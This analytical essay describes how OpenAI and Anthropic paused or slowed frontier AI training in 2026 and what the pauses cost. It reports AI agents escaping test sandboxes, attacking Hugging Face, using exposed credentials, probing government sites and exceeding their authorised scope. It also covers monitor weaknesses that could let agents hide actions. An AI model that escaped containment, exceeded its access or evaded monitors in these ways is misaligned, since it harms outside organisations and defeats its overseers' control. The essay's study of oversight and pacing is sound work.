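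OpenAI halted internal use of the model after several such incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole course of action instead of checking one step at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, gives no start date or length for the halt, but limited access had resumed several weeks earlier. The halt applied to one model's internal use, and OpenAI reported no stop to training.

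A far more serious incident had happened before OpenAI published this account. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment to the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took solutions to the test from its production database. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, along with a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

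Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it made the finding public the next day.

### What stopped in July and August

OpenAI first responded by pausing any work on its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also shut down the prototype and encrypted it.

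In the better-known pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened their training environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but did not give its start or end dates. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

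By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, having decided on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI paused work on it wherever security fell short of a stricter standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

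OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it slowed those versions more than the one about to go on sale.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products during the August pause. OpenAI described limits on RL and on the use of models with tools, but it did not mention stopping pretraining. It began releasing Astra, under the name GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A few days later, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

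OpenAI justified the release with its own tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute got a more worrying result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The results don't contradict each other, because the tests were different. But OpenAI's result shows only that Astra behaved well in one kind of situation, and the institute's figures appeared more than three weeks after the release began.

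### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use with tools. This pause was much broader than the one in August, which had allowed smaller training runs and evaluations to continue.

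News organisations gave different reasons for the pause. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected it to incidents from the summer. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes agents that went beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. OpenAI's own explanation fits the dates better. The company says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on the day the research model got out. The news about government websites may still have pressured the company to explain itself or prolong the pause.

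Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut models down. It published the results in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

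The central finding was fairly modest. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* includes OpenAI's statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That leaves open the possibility of a difficult route that agents could use undetected, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, which would help only if someone could stop the escape in time.

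No outside evaluator is known to have checked the repairs before training resumed. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company, but they finished on 11 August, before the September incident. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

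OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition depended on the company's own confidence, so an outsider couldn't have used it to argue that the restart came too early. A better condition would have named in advance the tests, the result needed to pass them, and someone outside the company to check it.

The pause probably slowed research inside OpenAI, because staff could not use the best models with tools for about a third of September. OpenAI has since reported a 62% rise in researchers' use of agents from September to October, which may be partly a recovery from the pause.

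### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

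Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for being far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. This was one reason OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its instructions and limits. Evidently, an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next, so it is risky to treat the tests that cleared one model as evidence about its successor.

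OpenAI made this decision before the model had caused any known harm outside the company. But withholding a release slows AI less than stopping training does.

### What rivals did during the pauses

The table lists rivals' launches alongside OpenAI's decisions, from the August pause to the October restart. The dates come from 2026 news reports: the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*; 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI) and *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*; Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*; iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*; Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*; and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

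| Date | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Largest RL run and some Astra work on hold | Meta releases Muse Glimmer |
| 12 August | Same | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 21 August | Same | DeepSeek releases an experimental V4 Flash |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest RL run | |
| 1 September | Some smaller runs still on hold | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | Same | Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash |
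| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September | Begins the wider pause | |
| 22 September | Training on hold | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Training on hold | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| 1 October | Resumes training | |

Rivals kept launching models when OpenAI stopped training its own, but it is much harder to tell from launches whether they slowed their training. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the September pause began, so it must have trained most or all of the model earlier and could have stopped all its training on 20 September without delaying the release. If a competitor had slowed its training in August, the effect on its products might not appear until winter.

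The evidence about Anthropic is better. Two of the unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic finished training between August and October, so at least one rival completed large training runs around the time of OpenAI's pauses. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In August, a PYMNTS headline described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. But by mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was saying that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Both companies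 gave their own reasons for holding back, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI's example influenced them, though a public pause by one leading developer may make it easier for others to admit to theirs.

The pauses had at most a small effect on the frontier. The two-week RL pause and the 11-day September pause lasted 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for that long, the frontier would have lost about one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where it has recently risen 14 points a year. That is far too little to detect in the published scores. Holding the largest run until 28 August may have caused a longer delay, up to about five and a half weeks if OpenAI would otherwise have started the run on the day it traced the attack to its own agents.

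Even a delay that long would probably have held back the world's best model only if OpenAI was ahead at the time, and outsiders can't tell from public scores whether it was.

### The "real competitive cost"

In OpenAI's November post *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI should become. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but gave no figure.

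The available revenue reports show no sign of a loss. On 13 August, the Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). At the end of September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put recurring revenue near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Neither figure is audited, and a rise of about three-quarters in less than seven weeks is so large that the two reports may have measured different things.

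Even accurate figures would be a poor test of OpenAI's claim. Customers pay for models the company has already released, and a pause in training doesn't affect those models. The damage would come months later, if the next model arrived late and customers had moved to a rival.

OpenAI also had more demand than it could serve. In early September, between the two main pauses, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Chips that are not training a model can, in principle, serve customers. A company short of capacity may therefore lose less from a brief training pause than one with chips to spare, although OpenAI has not said that it moved any capacity this way.

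*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) listed some cynical explanations for the slowdown at the leading developers. They may have wanted to keep out competitors or cut spending before going public, or they may have run out of computing power. These explanations don't account very well for what OpenAI did, because the company restarted its most expensive RL run as soon as the new requirements were in place and added a monitoring system that uses more computing power.

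That monitoring is the only burden OpenAI has quantified. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it does not plan to charge customers for this. If the supply of chips is fixed, the monitored work keeps 1/1.2 of its former capacity, or about 83%. Over a year, this equals losing two months of that work, which is more than the two main pauses combined. The comparison is rough, because the overhead varies widely between types of work and progress doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. But it suggests that the permanent safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pauses that made the news.

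The commercial cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to see. OpenAI gave up a planned October release shortly after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which by late September led the general ranking of AI models kept by the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's claim of a competitive cost is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the company can say how large it was, and the September pause probably accounts for only part of it.

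### Restraint after the event

OpenAI paused training three times in response to incidents it had already suffered. The company itself chose what to stop, set the conditions for restarting, and judged whether it had met them.

Self-restraint arguably still worked. OpenAI interrupted valuable work without an order from anyone, while its rivals went on releasing models. It also reacted faster the second time. After the July attack ended, OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were behind it, whereas it says the September pause began on the day of the incident. Some of the changes are meant to prevent incidents. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported Altman saying in September that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to begin, before certain RL runs that should make a model much more capable.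 Staff are also expected to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. These rules could keep the next incident from becoming as serious as the one in July.

The case that restraint came too late is stronger, because OpenAI already had a clear warning. Before it was halted, the long-horizon model had shown that a persistent model would look for ways out of its sandbox. OpenAI had built safeguards against this, but left them off during the July test to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to turn off refusals, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely enough to notice an escape. OpenAI now believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack.

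The repairs that followed were also incomplete. In September, a model escaped through a configuration error despite the stricter security OpenAI had introduced over the summer. Agents that tested the company's defences afterwards found more ways to escape. OpenAI was slow to learn how far the problem extended. On 28 July, it described a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those incidents may have been minor, but OpenAI had restarted its largest training run while it was still finding out what its existing models had done.

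Some delay in recognising new dangers is unavoidable. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do in use, and the first halt supports that claim. The argument is much weaker for July and September, when the company already knew that its models might try to escape.

OpenAI could also fix the immediate problems within weeks, so neither main pause lasted longer than the lead one frontier developer typically has over another. Altman said in September that pacing would be "well worth" it, but the company has not yet had to choose between restarting training with a known weakness and waiting six months while its rivals moved ahead.

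## Anthropic's delayed training run and waiting period

OpenAI stopped training after its models got out of their test environments. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own decision to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. He also announced a trial rule: for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use it for research on making future models more capable. The delay got most of the headlines, but the waiting period would probably slow AI more if Anthropic kept it, because it would apply to each such model.

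### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic delayed the training run because it wanted time to protect its model weights better against theft and to improve the next model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. However, the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, described incidents involving four models, which reached outside computer systems during tests because a testing partner had left their internet access on. One of them found a stored password and used it to take control of somebody else's system, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

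Anthropic said it is using the extra weeks to move more technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, RL and running finished models. More than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leads, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the moves affect roughly 3% of staff, but a much larger share of the people who make its models more capable.

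Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that staff must now use tightly restricted computing clusters to train and run the most sensitive models. Anthropic is reworking its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It hasn't published a test that the work must pass, so this condition has the same weakness as OpenAI's condition for resuming training in October.

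Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that this research will make up for some but not all of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* explains. It had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier. The hold is narrower than the halt to advanced releases that some news reports described, such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one model while it went on testing it, according to the Sambad English report. This step matters more for the pace of AI because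 it takes a research tool away from Anthropic's own staff.

### How a waiting period slows the next model

When Anthropic finishes training a model, its researchers can use it to help develop the next one. It writes code, runs experiments and suggests changes to the training method. If it does this better than the previous model did, the researchers finish the next model sooner, and that model then speeds up work on its own successor. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is only partial today because people still direct the research.

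During a waiting period, capabilities researchers must keep using the previous model. Anthropic's rule lets staff use the new model for security and safety research during the 14 days, once the company has judged it safe for internal use. The wait also gives people time to study the model before it helps shape its successor. Anthropic told investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

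The delay depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose it lets researchers work *r* times as fast as the previous one did, and the wait lasts *w* days. In that time they do *w* days of work at the old speed, which would have taken them *w*/*r* days with the new model. The next model is therefore late by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

as long as it takes more than *w* days to build.

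| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A waiting period slows research only slightly while each new model adds little to it, but the effect grows as models take over more of the work. At present the effect is probably modest. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the company's scores are rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, losing AI's contribution would cut the present pace by about 38%. A 14-day wait could then set research back by at most about five days, even if researchers had to return to the AI help they had a year ago. The actual loss should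 be smaller, because they only return to the previous model.

The delays add up from one model to the next, so it matters which models have to wait. If a single model makes research ten times faster, the rule delays Anthropic by 0.9 of a waiting period. If the same speed-up comes in ten equal steps and every step has to wait, the total delay is about two waiting periods. But if Anthropic decides that the small steps don't advance the frontier, it never has to wait. A company that wanted to weaken the rule without openly breaking it could improve its models in smaller increments.

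Anthropic could also define safety research loosely. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical post, points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capabilities research. That line is hard to draw even in good faith. For example, a model that finds faults in an RL environment may keep the next model from learning to cheat, but may also make it better at the task.

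Postponing a pretraining run is different because better models come from better methods and data as well as more computing power. Researchers can keep improving the methods and data with small experiments during the delay. If Anthropic starts in January, it can use what it has learned since November. The model will arrive six weeks late, but it should be better than one begun in November.

Anthropic therefore mostly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. In the formula, this resembles a single 42-day wait. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, the loss is about four days of research.

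### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has made numerical estimates for all of these measures. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

He used two later milestones for waiting periods. The first is an AI that does AI research as well as the best humans, which could fully automate AI research and development. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

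| Waiting period | Delay to the automated researcher | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures come from a simulation of how AI automates its own development. In the version the group published in December 2025, the speed of research depends on coding by people and AI, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research makes training more efficient. That efficiency, along with more chips, produces models that do more of the coding and have better taste, which speeds up research again. Two limits slow this cycle, since experiments still need chips and each improvement in method is harder to find than the one before.

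A waiting period affects every cycle of this loop, because the AI doing the research is always out of date by at least the length of the wait. Postponing a pretraining run affects the loop only once, and research continues during the delay.

The results for waiting periods roughly match the simple formula. Two successive doublings of research speed cause a delay of one full waiting period, and four cause a delay of two. This rough check shows that the estimates don't depend on unusual features of the simulation, but they do depend on AI greatly speeding up research. If AI helps less than the group expects, the milestones come later anyway and a waiting period delays them by less.

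For the 60-to-90-day case, Lifland assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement in a model, so a company couldn't avoid it by upgrading in small steps. He calls this assumption generous. He also stresses that the waiting-period figures in the table are medians of wide distributions of simulated delays, so the real delay from each measure could be much shorter or longer.

Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the delay from postponing the run. The simulation also covers only the run itself and assumes that other research continues. But Anthropic has taken well over 100 technical people off their previous work, which will slow its progress on capabilities while they are away, whether or not the run starts in January.

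Even so, AI Futures' estimate of two or three days is only 5 to 7% of six weeks, the upper limit given by simple lead arithmetic. That limit applies to a developer that is at least six weeks ahead and stops all its work on capabilities. Both figures rest on the assumption that Anthropic is ahead.

Amodei described the delay as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. He is right about the commercial race, because customers may get Anthropic's next model six weeks later than planned and a rival can use those weeks to win them over. But Amodei is measuring the time lost on one product, while Lifland measures how much time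 the delay adds before AI becomes dangerous, which can be tiny even when the product delay is large.

A company that adopts a waiting period alone is also limited by the length of its lead. A four-week delay fits within the one to four months that leads have typically lasted. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months mostly exceeds that range, so a rival that didn't wait would probably reach the milestone first. Amodei proposes a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, but has voluntarily adopted only a 14-day wait. Lifland welcomes both but wants the legal wait to be longer. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and by his own figures even a 90-day wait would add only a few months of delay.

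### Embedded evaluators as a check on the promise

A rival that might slow down in return has to know that Anthropic is really waiting. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but they can't see when a training run begins, which model a researcher is using, or what for. Tech Trenches makes the same point about the postponed run, noting that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run start.

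The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could fill this gap. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had taken in six METR employees. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

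The publication terms are fairly strong. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it sought.

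METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom one. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

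Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic has not announced a fee for METR. METR has not previously taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It is less independent in other respects, because Anthropic chose it and could choose another evaluator.

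OpenAI has not publicly named anyone to a comparable post. The closest equivalent has been the review of its monitoring by METR and Redwood Research, which ended in August.

thezvi's complaint that evaluators don't get everything an employee does is correct, and the most important gap at Anthropic is model architecture, the internal design of a model. Customer data and legally privileged documents are off limits too, but an evaluator of AI risk can usually manage without those. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with other developers and could leak it. The company says it tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

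Architecture can matter a lot for safety. Some designs let a model do much of its reasoning in text that people can read, while others would have it reason in numbers that people can't interpret. An evaluator who doesn't know the design may misjudge how well the company can monitor the model. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters more generally that information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

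Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that large banks get teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established practice, while the six people in Anthropic's arrangement will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He still thinks having them is better than not having them. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight that people have been asking for.

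A more serious difference between METR and a bank examiner is power. The examiner works for the state, and the bank can't send him away. If he finds a serious problem, his agency can order the bank to fix it, while METR can only publish its findings.

However, publishing may be enough to verify a waiting period. The evaluators would need to know when training ended, which jobs used the new model over the following 14 days, and what those jobs were for. Employee-level access to internal tools could show them the first two, and they are qualified to judge the third. They could then report whether Anthropic had kept the rule, without revealing anything useful to competitors.

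A report on whether Anthropic kept a 14-day rule would be much easier to publish in a useful form than METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research speed, which dealt with methods that rivals could copy. That study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

Amodei has suggested that an evaluator could judge which research counts as work on capabilities. But according to Tech Trenches, his essay doesn't commit Anthropic to having anyone check the 14 days or to publishing a log of how staff used the model. Until METR does that checking, either at Anthropic's request or as part of examining the company's practices, other developers have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

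### What Anthropic told investors

Before Amodei wrote about slower training, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed the start of pretraining for a new model by over a month so that it could better protect its weights from theft. The Hindustan Times called this a pause in training, but the company described it as a delayed start.

This was probably the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. The stage of training, the security reason and the approximate length all match, though Anthropic has not confirmed this and Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. If it was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it at least five weeks before he announced it, and before METR published its findings on the company's speed.

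Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter covered by the prospectus. Anthropic therefore can't rely on its existing products for long. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which draws on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft of the prospectus, reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract.

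Anthropic's costs are much harder to cut. It has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and it owes much of this whether or not it uses them. At the end of June it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can afford to start a training run six weeks late. A stop of a year or more would be harder to afford, because sales would fall as its models aged while it kept paying rent.

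In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded from the prospectus that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic doesn't intend to pace the frontier on its own. He also described its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and said the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. These are his summaries, not Anthropic's wording. The waiting period is a small exception to the first conclusion, since Anthropic adopted it on its own. It is harder to reconcile with the second, because it slows the process that, on his reading, Anthropic told shareholders it must master to avoid losing to rivals.

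Anthropic's investors can't easily force it to drop the waiting period. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues, so investors can't outvote them on those matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. A falling share price could still put pressure on the company by making it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares.

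### Whether the delay was a cheap gesture

Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches argues that the company used the same fact twice, disclosing it as a risk before the listing and presenting it as evidence of leadership afterwards. The post also compares the delay unfavourably with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei later said that holding Mythos back had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. The six-week delay is much shorter, and the models that bring in money this quarter came out on schedule.

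The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster. It is hard to conclude more than that, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy the shares that day regardless of what Amodei had written.

Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its prospectus, as a risk factor that might cost investors money, and they would read it before deciding what to pay. This timing also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company inventing a delay to please the market would be unlikely to announce it there first. A false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something.

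Anthropic had already responded in September to the complaint that it was still releasing models, when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. It said its call for a slower pace was mostly about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon, and not about the models it was then selling. The distinction is fair, but it means the company's unreleased models need the most scrutiny, and outsiders know least about those.

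On the available evidence, the postponed run may be expensive for Anthropic and do little for anyone else. Releasing a model six weeks late can cost a lot of revenue, while AI Futures estimates that the gain in safety time is a few days. If Anthropic uses those weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be far larger than the delay suggests, but the company has published no measure of that.

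The waiting period has barely slowed Anthropic so far. That will change if a new model doubles the speed of the company's research, because keeping the rule would then mean giving up a week of progress on that model's successor while a competitor with a similar model might not be waiting.

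## Plans for rival developers to slow down together

A developer that waits alone gains the world little time if its rivals keep working, so most plans to slow development try to get several companies to wait at once. The best-known early attempt was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity's survival. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

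Setting the limit at GPT-4's level weakened the proposal. GPT-4 was the best model in the world and stayed so for about a year, so the limit would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while everyone else was free to catch up. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act. But it had no way to check what laboratories were doing, and no government took up the request.

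### The plans of 2026

By late 2025 the companies were asking for something similar in softer terms. Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that OpenAI recommended that frontier developers agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the race between them. Anthropic was more specific in June 2026. Felstead writes that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, after settling what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

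The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to help build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, so that society would have the option later. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both published their own plans within months. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

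Amodei justified his September plan by saying that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His first step was for every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, which a company can do alone. The second was for developers in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things he suggested they might limit: the computing power used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they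 could verify compliance. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declared their support within hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

In November Amodei proposed putting most of the plan into law. His five principles for legislation are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. To pace the frontier, he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements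 in safety and security.

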